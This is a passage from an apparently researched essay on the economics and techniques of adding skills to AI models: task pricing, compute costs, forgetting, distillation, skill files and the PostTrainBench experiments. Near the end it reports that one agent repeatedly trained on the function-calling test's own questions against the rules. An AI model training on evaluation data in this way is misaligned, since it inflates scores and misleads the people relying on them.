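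| Coverage | Any examples of the skill | The steps an analyst took to build a workbook | An owner's reasons for dropping a dish |

Forethought uses the analyst's missing steps as its example of a coverage gap. Reinforcement learning can often work without those steps, because the model's attempts can be graded against the finished workbook. An owner's reasons for dropping a dish are harder to do without, because there is no finished answer to compare attempts with.

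### What laboratories pay

Much of the public information on prices comes from the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed. Several of them said a task costs $200 to $2,000. One founder had heard of $20,000, but only rarely, and that price is for especially complex software engineering tasks. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a close copy of a product like Slack, the workplace chat program, costs about $300,000.

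An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same material to other laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on American data companies with Chinese customers, points out that a second sale costs the vendor almost nothing. A laboratory that wants exclusive use therefore has to compensate the vendor for the lost sales.

Prices for the hardest tasks seem to have risen since those interviews. In July 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis said on their podcast that laboratories would pay more than $10,000 for a top coding task, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report by 许. Such a task has to be difficult and unambiguous, and an engineer may need a whole day to design it.

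Tasks in finance are also becoming elaborate. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals. In one, the agent has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark. The agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that later messages had replaced.

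Halluminate, which built the benchmark, sells practice environments for finance. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that their complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. If prices rose at the same rate, the price of a task would go from $1,000 to between $8,000 and $16,000 within two years. That is probably too pessimistic for a buyer with a fixed goal, such as reliable cash-flow forecasts, who can stop buying harder tasks once the goal is met. A laboratory competing for the best model in finance has to keep buying them.

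### Why checking limits the supply

The former bankers working for OpenAI usually built one workbook a week each. At that rate, 100 of them would need 30 weeks to build 3,000. In theory, 1,000 bankers could build them in three weeks, but reviewers would then have to check 1,000 workbooks a week.

Barber and Denain's interviewees thought quality was the real difficulty. One founder said it is hard to manage experts and control quality, though not that hard to find the experts, and called maintaining quality at scale "the number one bottleneck". Another said the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to produce more tasks of the required standard. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the work, which would leave the laboratory paying expert rates for something its own model might have written.

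Someone also has to check each task's difficulty by running it on a current model, because buyers usually want a pass rate of at least 2–3%. If every attempt fails, the task may be hard or impossible, and one way to find out which is to have another expert try to solve it without seeing the answer.

### The compute for each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much computing power a laboratory spends on one task. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, and they conclude that laboratories should pay more for them. Their calculation goes as follows:

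- An attempt at a leading training task took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. They expected this to grow fivefold within a year, to 500,000.
- Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost customers $15 per million output tokens. At that price, one attempt costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
- If the laboratory uses the task five times, across its experiments and final training runs, the total is $2,400.

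The price is the weakest part of the estimate. A customer's $15 covers more than the cost of running the computers, and the SemiAnalysis analysts put Anthropic's margin on this kind of sale at 85% or more. If the same margin applied to Grok 4, the $2,400 would fall to $360. Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a laboratory that trains on a chip can't also rent out its time. This is reasonable for a laboratory that has more customers than it can serve, but $360 is closer to the real cost for one whose chips sit idle at night. The number of tokens is also uncertain, since many tasks are short and some hard software tasks use millions of tokens.

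They argue that it makes little sense to spend $100 on a task and then $2,400 training on it. If 30% of the tasks in a training set were broken, the share OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, the laboratory would waste an average of $720 of compute per task, so it would be worth paying up to that much extra per task to find the faults beforehand. If compute were $360 per task, the average waste would be only $108. The case for expensive tasks is therefore much weaker when compute is cheap, unless training on broken tasks also gives the model bad habits.

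### The price of one skill

Suppose a developer needs 3,000 tasks to teach a model financial modelling, at $1,000 per task. Both numbers are illustrative, though $1,000 is within the range of task prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because coding includes many skills and DeepSeek extracted its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

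| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 3,000 at $1,000 | $3.0 million |
| Compute | 3,000 at $2,400 | $7.2 million |
| Environment | One close copy of a complex product | $0.3 million |
| **Total** | | **$10.5 million** |

A thousand such skills would cost $10.5 billion. The total depends far more on some assumptions than on others:

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of one skill |
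|---|---|
| Ten skills share the environment | $10.2 million |
| AI systems build the tasks for $100 each | $7.8 million |
| Compute costs $360 per task | $4.4 million |
| Both of the last two changes | $1.7 million |
| The developer buys exclusive rights at 4.5 times the price | $22.1 million |
| Tasks cost $10,000 each | $37.5 million |

Sharing an environment saves very little because the copy of the software is a small part of the total cost. Even cutting the price of tasks by 90% would save only about a quarter of the total. If AI systems can build good tasks without people, compute will account for nearly all of the remaining cost.

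Reusing the tasks themselves saves more. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories buy website copies once and keep them for later models, and that they also save records of old attempts to use in other stages of training. If a laboratory already has the tasks and the environment, another training run on all 3,000 tasks costs $1.44 million at Mechanize's price. The saving shrinks as models improve and the old tasks become too easy. ChinaTalk adds that a laboratory that waits long enough might as well have a model such as GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides instead of buying one.

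If transfer supplied 900 of the thousand skills, the other 100 would cost $1.05 billion. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who is in charge of reinforcement learning products at the data company Scale AI, says there is proof of some generalisation but that it has "fundamental limitations". He isn't a neutral judge, because Scale AI would sell less if transfer were strong.

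Laboratories' purchases are better evidence of how far skills transfer. Wu says four of the top five American laboratories with closed models pay for Halluminate's finance environments. They would have little reason to do so if practice in coding and mathematics already made their models excellent at finance. However, a laboratory might pay millions for a small lead over its rivals, so these purchases suggest only that transfer is incomplete.

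### Can a laboratory afford a thousand skills?

Of the $10.5 billion, $3.3 billion would pay for tasks and environments. That was a lot in September 2025, when Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, as Barber and Denain mention. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the leading laboratories to spend well over $10 billion in total on such data that year.

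The suppliers have grown as well. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports annualised gross revenues of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, three companies that hire experts to produce training data. Their combined revenue is already more than the thousand skills would cost, although it includes revenue from other kinds of data. If each task took an expert one day, the 3 million tasks would take 12,000 experts a year of 250 working days, not counting the time needed to check their work.

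The other $7.2 billion is compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, so the thousand skills would use 38% of it. They would use a smaller share of the company's whole compute budget, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts at about $50 billion for the year. Anthropic spends on a similar scale. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that goes on serving customers, who brought in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

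A leading laboratory could therefore pay for a thousand widely used skills over two or three years without changing its business much. At the same price, 100,000 skills would cost about $1 trillion, which it couldn't afford. Skills specific to one workplace should each need far fewer tasks than a whole profession, but there are far more such skills. So cost is unlikely to delay an AI that builds financial models, but teaching an AI the habits of every restaurant could be too expensive unless it learns them on the job.

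### Records that companies keep to themselves

These prices apply only when someone knows how to do the work and is free to sell that knowledge. Much of the best material on office work is in companies' emails, chats and project files, and Forethought says that most companies currently refuse to share it. Sellers of AI systems even win business by promising never to train on a customer's data. A company that has spent years learning how to price a certain kind of loan has good reason not to help train a model that its competitors can also use.

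Some companies do sell access to their records. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that about 70 organisations, including law firms, finance firms and research laboratories, have licensed records to the Paris startup OOAK. OOAK pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal, mostly to companies with 50 to 500 employees, and turns the records into practice environments. The records can link a stock order to evidence of whether the goods reached the warehouse, which gives a grader a real outcome to check. A restaurant group could supply something similar by matching its bread orders with its deliveries and sales.

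Getting the records ready takes time. OOAK's software replaces each person's name with the same substitute everywhere, so readers can still follow a decision from an email to a project file. Staff then look for personal details that the automatic checks missed, and the company that supplied the records has to approve the release. That company also chooses which records OOAK may see. It is likely to hold back its most valuable methods and its most embarrassing mistakes, although a model could learn a lot from both.

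Forethought expects data owners to become less reluctant to sell, because an AI company could pay them, perhaps in its own shares, more than they would ever earn by keeping the data secret. It finds another arrangement more convincing, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it, protecting the firm's advantage. This is plausible for large firms, but it gives up the savings from spreading the cost of a skill across many firms. A chain of 500 restaurants that paid $10.5 million for its own model would spend $21,000 per restaurant, while an independent café would have to cover the full cost itself.

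Exclusive deals could also fail because the firm doesn't trust the AI company, or because employees refuse to help train their replacement. Forethought thinks firms will find it very hard to hold out once one competitor has adopted AI. That seems right for banks, which compete closely on the cost of routine work. It applies less to a neighbourhood restaurant whose customers come for the cook.

The law may restrict what a firm can sell, even if the firm is willing. A bank's files on a takeover contain its clients' secrets, so the bank often can't release them without permission. Forethought doubts that legal barriers to using customer data will cause much delay, and OOAK's agreements show that law and finance firms can license at least some records. But removing names isn't always enough to disguise a deal, because the size of the companies and the date may identify it.

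Other data don't exist until someone runs an experiment. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, about 67 times Mechanize's figure for a task on a computer. Trying out a menu on paying customers is also slow and expensive, and a bad menu drives some of them away.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

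Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people times four months is 4,000 months, or 333 years. The estimate assumes that the whole world is cooperating to do this quickly, and that AI systems can by then learn from experience about as efficiently as people.

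The recordings wouldn't be very expensive. If each person received $1,000 a month for wearing the camera while doing their normal job, they would cost $4 million. At 40 hours a week, they would total about 680,000 hours. At Dwarkesh Patel's rate of a million tokens per hour of video, that makes 680 billion tokens, or roughly 5% of the amount of text used to train Llama 3, so the quantity of data wouldn't be the problem for a single job.

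The plan looks very good for financial modelling because analysts do most of the work on a screen and a workbook takes days rather than months. If a thousand analysts each built one workbook a week, they would record about 17,000 in 17 weeks, each from the empty file to the final check. That would fill the gap in coverage that Forethought describes. Asking the analysts a few questions about their assumptions would make the recordings more useful.

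If the same 333 years of recordings came from restaurant owners, no recording would last longer than four months, so none would show a full year of trade or the results of most decisions about staff and menus. Recording 333 owners for a year each would give the same total and include every season, but it would take three times as long. Either way, there would be few examples of rare events. If an owner negotiates a lease once every ten years, the whole collection would contain about 33 negotiations.

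The cameras would also miss tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. A video shows a cook tasting a sauce and adding salt, but it doesn't record the taste, and the cook's explanation may leave out some of what they noticed. The film would include every waiter and guest who walked past, so the owner's permission might not be enough.

Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, like an apprentice. More cameras would not speed this up. For example, if only one person at a café knows which regulars will accept a substitute when the rye bread runs out, the AI can gather that experience only as fast as customers come in.

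## Can the skill be added without weakening others?

Training a model to build spreadsheets can make it worse at following instructions or writing code. This forgetting matters most when a developer adds skills one after another, because each addition can damage all the earlier ones. The developer can limit the damage by choosing the training method carefully, or avoid it by adding skills without changing the model's weights.

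### Why skills interfere

A model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each skill. Training on spreadsheets changes weights that the model also uses for other work, and the algorithm adjusts them only to improve performance on spreadsheets.

A toy model with two weights shows how learning a new task can make a model fail an old one. Suppose it does the old task correctly when the weights add up to 2, and both weights start at 1. It does the new task correctly when the first weight plus twice the second equals 6. Ordinary training on the new task takes the shortest route to a correct answer, which moves the weights to 1.6 and 2.2. They now add up to 3.8, so the model fails the old task. Weights of −2 and 4 would have worked for both tasks, but nothing in the new training steered the model towards weights that would keep the old skill.

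Large models have much more room for new skills. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied robot-control models that learned tasks one after another with little forgetting, and it gives their size as one reason. But training can weaken old skills even when the examples are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that supervised fine-tuning fits the style of the examples as well as their content, and that fitting the style can make an AI system fail on questions it used to answer correctly.

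### Learning from examples and from attempts

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks.

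Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found much the same in larger models. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss in score on several others, including two safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a bigger model. A negative loss in the table means the average score on the other tasks rose slightly.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
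|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both teams think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. This makes the model more likely to do some things it already does, while training on someone else's examples may pull it far from its usual behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the model write new examples at the start of each round of supervised fine-tuning and keeping the correct ones. The model learned the task about as well as before and forgot little or nothing.

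This remedy works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it never passes a task, the developer has to start by training it on examples from people, which is the kind of training that causes the most forgetting. Adding a skill the model completely lacks is therefore likely to weaken its other skills more than improving one it partly has.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old skills either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. With GRPO, the algorithm in the cash-flow forecast example, the model's average score across the five tasks was 59.3% when each was tested straight after training on it. By the end of the sequence, that average had fallen to 48.5%. With supervised fine-tuning it fell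 further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. The GRPO model's final navigation score was 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training.

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they used old datasets, which a model may have seen in pretraining and so can retain more easily. They used recent, unfamiliar tasks instead. They also trained on five tasks in a row, whereas Chen and colleagues trained on one, so the two results are compatible. Training on five tasks in a row is closer to what a developer adding hundreds of skills would do.

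One proposed remedy records which weights moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. With this method, the average fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. The result is impressive, but so far it has been reported only by the method's inventors and only for models with up to 8 billion weights.

Earlier training can also make a later skill harder to learn. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes this in a model trained on general conversation and mathematics in turn. A developer who tests only for forgetting would miss this problem, because the old skills may be intact while the new one stops improving too soon.

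### Choosing how to add a skill

| Method | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on old and new tasks together | Keeping the old tasks and running them again | One score rises as another falls |
| Small add-on weights | Storing the add-ons and choosing between them | The new skill stays weak, or two add-ons conflict |
| Merging separately trained models | Training a specialist for each skill | The merged model is worse than each specialist at its own skill |
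| Distilling specialists into one model | Training the specialists, then training the combined model | The combined model gets only part of a specialist's gain |
| Routing between models | Keeping several models running | A request goes to the wrong model, or needs two |
| Written instructions and tools | Writing the material, and space in the context window | The model ignores the instructions, or follows them where they don't fit |

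Retraining on a mixture would have solved the problem of the two weights, because each update would have been based on mistakes on both tasks. But the cost grows with the number of old skills. Suppose a model has 100 skills, each trained on 3,000 tasks. At Mechanize's price for compute, the training run for a new skill costs $1.44 million. Rehearsing just 10% of the old tasks would cost another $14.4 million. Rehearsing 1% would add only $1.44 million, doubling the total, but 30 tasks per skill may not be enough to protect the old skills. The developer also may no longer have the old tasks, particularly if they came from a customer's private records.

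LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A typical block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while the adapter is on, it can affect everything the model does. *Simple Recipe Works* attributes the limited forgetting in its robots to adapters, reinforcement learning and a large pretrained model, so an adapter alone may not be enough.

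Merging combines the weights of specialists that started from the same model. If a weight was 0.50 at the start, 0.56 in the spreadsheet specialist and 0.48 in the negotiation specialist, a simple average gives 0.52. The merged weight keeps a third of the spreadsheet specialist's change and moves in the opposite direction to the negotiation specialist's. Averaging takes hardly any computation, and it works better when the specialists changed different weights. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists and then trains the merged model further with those specialists as teachers.

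Routing avoids forgetting altogether, because a program sends each request to one of several separate models, and training one doesn't affect the others. The "experts" inside many large models are different. They are parts of a single model that developers train together, and nobody assigns one to spreadsheets and another to law. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a model that has 384 experts in each layer and uses 6 of them for each token.

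### Building one model from many specialists

Several developers now train specialist models separately and combine them by distillation. DeepSeek trains more than ten, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own subject. A single student model then generates its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's predictions on them. DeepSeek used this method to replace a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, and claims that it largely avoids the losses in ability common with mixed training and with merging models' weights. This claim is hard to judge because the published comparisons don't include the specialists alongside the combined model.

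Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, published the comparison for its own model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the student before distillation, the best teacher on each test, and the student afterwards:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
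| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools to help customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

A specialist was the best teacher on seven of the 12 results, and the combined model matched or beat it on five of those seven. This is good evidence that one model can hold several specialists' skills. But the report claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every subject, and its figures contradict this. In web search, the combined model gained only 2.9 points, compared with the specialist's 9.2. In creative writing, the best teacher was an earlier version of the combined model, which still lost 3.9 points.

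The web-search specialist was also the only one of the seven trained on examples instead of by reinforcement learning. A student that learns from its own attempts may rarely try the searches this teacher would make, so it would get little useful correction. This is a guess from one result, but if it is right, skills taught by demonstration are harder to combine, as well as more damaging to other skills when added.

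Distillation can also limit what the combined model learns. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists without any reward from graders, deliberately giving up the chance for the combined model to surpass them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes doing the same with seven. Xiaomi's method can add the grader's score to the specialist's guidance, which may be why its combined model sometimes did better than the specialist.

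Running the teachers takes a lot of engineering. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000. At two bytes per number, saving one teacher's probabilities for a million-token attempt would take about 256 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead saves a smaller set of numbers from which it can recalculate the probabilities, and loads each teacher only when needed. Motif's developers compare the probabilities only for the token the student chose. This uses far fewer resources, but DeepSeek reports that it often makes training unstable.

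Developers can build a financial-modelling specialist separately, so their work on it can't damage the main model. The risk comes in the final distillation, which covers all the skills together. Many teams can therefore work in parallel, and the laboratory can combine their results in the next release. This suits skills that can wait a few months better than a skill that one customer needs tomorrow.

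### Instruction files written by people and by models

Written instructions are much faster to add. Anthropic's Agent Skills format packages them in a folder with a text file and optional scripts and templates. An agent reads the folder when a task seems to need it.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such files on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, with and without files written by people. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 19.1% to 33.3% in finance and economics. That is a large gain for a few pages of text, but an agent that fails two thirds of finance and economics tasks still needs close supervision.

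The researchers also asked three of the agents to write their own files before starting work:

| Agent | Change with files written by people | Change with its own files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents sometimes failed to find the files they had written, and some of the files contained errors stated as fact. Writing the files also took effort away from the task. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the experiment in which the loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the set-up.

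Models can write useful files if a system improves the drafts automatically. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents had a pass rate of 60.7% with files optimised this way, compared with 56.4% with files written by people, 45.5% with no files and 42.9% with the agent's own unimproved files. The human-written files may not have been the best possible, since *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some of them explained things agents could already do. Even so, a model's poor first draft is weak evidence that people will have to keep writing these files.

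Instructions leave the weights unchanged, but they can still weaken a skill while in use. The human-written files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that the files sometimes led the system to replace a good approach with an unnecessarily complicated one. A developer can fix this by editing or deleting the file, which is far easier than undoing a change to the weights.

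### Jobs that need two skills

A system can keep all its skills and still fail to use them together. Suppose an agent is negotiating a restaurant's lease, and the landlord offers lower rent in return for a ten-year term. The agent has to put the offer into its financial model, notice that the restaurant would run out of cash if sales fell in the third year, and ask for a break clause. An agent that is good at both negotiation and financial modelling may still accept the offer without first testing it in the model.

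One can estimate how many failures come from combining the skills. If the agent does the spreadsheet part correctly 90% of the time and the negotiation correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it should complete 81% of jobs that need both. If it completes only 60%, the other 21 points are probably due to poor coordination. If the same jobs tend to be hard in both ways, the failures overlap and the agent should complete more than 81%, so 21 points is an underestimate.

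There is little direct evidence on skills trained separately. Li and colleagues leave the question of when several instruction files help or interfere with one another to future work. In their most relevant result, tasks supplied with one file gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but those with four or more gained only 10.1. The smaller gain may be because the files conflicted or took up too much attention, or because tasks that need four or more files are harder.

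The way developers combine specialists is another reason to expect trouble. Xiaomi and Motif assign each training example to the specialist for its subject. A negotiation that depends on a spreadsheet has no obvious teacher, because a specialist in either skill may be poor at the other. The general training that comes first and practice on long office tasks may both teach some coordination. But good individual skills don't seem to be enough, since the agents in OSWorld 2.0 handled clicking and coding well but forgot constraints and missed new messages.

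The obvious remedy is to train on whole jobs. A developer can do this fairly easily for financial analysis by building tasks in which emails change the assumptions while the agent is working. Restaurant management is much harder to practise this way, because buying, staffing, pricing and cooking affect one another over months.

### What to test after an addition

After changing a model's weights, a developer needs to test the new skill, the old skills, some tasks that combine them, and safety behaviour, which fine-tuning often erodes. The developer should compare results task by task, because the average can stay the same while the model gets better at some tasks and worse at others. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes this happening even within a single run of reinforcement learning, where models lost the ability to solve problems they had already mastered.

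The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills:

**Pairs = number of skills × (number of skills − 1) ÷ 2**

A system with 100 skills has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs of skills, and one with 200 has 19,900. Adding the hundredth skill creates only 99 new pairs, but a change to shared weights could affect the 4,851 existing pairs too.

If the developer tests each skill or pair on 50 tasks, with four attempts at each, the 200 attempts would detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% about four times in five, assuming the attempts are independent. At $7.50 per attempt, testing the 100 skills separately costs $150,000 and testing all the pairs costs $7.4 million, which a leading laboratory could afford for a major release. Writing 50 tasks for each pair would cost far more, $247.5 million at $1,000 per task. The results would also be hard to use, because at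 the usual 5% significance level about 250 pairs would seem to have changed by chance alone.

Testing every pair is rarely necessary, because most pairs hardly ever occur in the same job. A restaurant manager needs to combine rotas with sales forecasts, but not with protein chemistry. Developers can use records of real work to find which combinations matter. They can also test many pairs together in one long job, since a job that uses ten skills contains 45 pairs. In principle, little more than 110 such jobs could cover all 4,950 pairs among 100 skills. When a job fails, the developer still has to find out which combination caused the failure.

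How the skill is added narrows the list further. If the developer adds an adapter or an instruction file, jobs that don't load it will run as before. The developer mainly needs to check whether the system loads it at the right times and what happens when it loads it by mistake. After changing the main weights, the developer has to check more skills, and the measured effect of one skill on another may not hold in reverse. In their transfer experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the effect of one subject on another also depends on the order of training.

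A quick first check, which needs no grader, is to run the old and new models on prompts from old tasks and measure how much their token probabilities differ. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the shift measured on the new task alone predicted forgetting fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variation in their language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later found that a larger shift went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though with only six runs for each combination of model and task.

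Luo and colleagues argue that the shift should be measured on the old tasks, and they prove a limit on how much damage a given shift can do. If scores run from 0 to 1:

**Largest possible fall in the score = √(length of answer in tokens × average KL divergence per token ÷ 2)**

For an answer of 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.001 per token, the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71. This guarantees only that the score will fall by no more than 71 points, which is useless for approving a release. Measuring the divergence still helps in deciding which old skills to check first, since a skill is more likely to have changed if its probabilities have moved a lot.

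Some combinations of skills deserve a full test even if they are rare, because a mistake would be expensive. For example, an agent that can negotiate with suppliers and make payments from the restaurant's bank account should be fully tested on both skills together, even if it combines them only a few times a year.

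## How far AI systems can run the training themselves

Greenblatt expects missing skills to cause little delay because he expects AI systems to add them. Adding a skill involves finding data, choosing a training method, running it and checking the result. Agents can already do some of this without help, but mostly when someone has given them a test that defines the skill.

### Ten hours with one chip

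*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how far AI agents can run training themselves. In each job, an agent gets a base model, which has been through pretraining but not the later stages, and a benchmark on which to improve it. The agent has ten hours, internet access and one H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers use for training. It gets the program that runs the benchmark, but no training data, starter code or recommended settings. It may not train on the benchmark's questions, alter the benchmark or submit a different model. Each agent has 28 separate jobs, one for each pairing of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with seven benchmarks.

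In one of these jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write short programs. The agent first tested the model on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours, the training hit a time limit when it was 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file and raised the model's score to 29%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37%. An experienced engineer would have estimated the training time before starting, but the agent recovered from its mistake without help.

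The work is cheap at this scale. Using Claude Opus 4.6 for all 28 jobs cost $600 to $750 in fees, and renting the chip cost up to $840, so the average cost was at most about $57 per job.

### What the scores consist of

Opus 4.6 had the best average in the March 2026 results, at 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without any training and 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models scored 51.1%.

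The average gives some benchmarks more weight than others:

**Weight of a benchmark = 1 ÷ (developers' score − base model's score), scaled so that the weights add up to 1**

With these weights, closing the whole gap between the base model and the developers' version is worth 6.2 points on every benchmark, however wide the gap is. Multiplying each of Opus 4.6's gains by its weight shows where its points came from:

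| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 1.7 |
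| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 1.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.6 |

More than a third of the gain came from function calling, which means writing a command for another program with exactly the right arguments. Almost a quarter came from science, but the trained models still did no better than guessing on GPQA, so they had probably just learned to give answers in a form the grader could read.

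Putting examples in the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. On six of the seven benchmarks, those examples did about as much as training by the agent Opus 4.6, together contributing 18.0 points to the average compared with 17.5 after training. The agent's whole lead came from function calling, where examples in the prompt didn't help. But the score there rose from almost nothing to 76% within ten hours, which suggests that the models could already understand the requests and mainly had to learn the required form.

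Rank and colleagues also expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. A model needs these skills to be useful, but teaching them is different from teaching it something it doesn't know, such as how a particular bank values a loan.

### Why one target is easier than many

On a few tasks, agents beat the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's release. Another run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for a release that Hugging Face had trained specifically to use tools. An agent also got Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's release. Rank and colleagues call that a substantial gain, but the test has only 448 questions, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

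The 89% also calls for some caution because the same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself, with three of the four base models. The public copy of the test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent often failed to notice. An AI judge checks each run, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed the check.

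A developer's post-training may take thousands of hours of chip time, but it has to serve many purposes. Google needed a model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, work in several languages and behave safely, while the agent only had to train for function calling. Rank and colleagues tested each finished model only on its target benchmark, so they didn't measure how the training affected its other skills. Some of those skills probably got worse, because all the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does.

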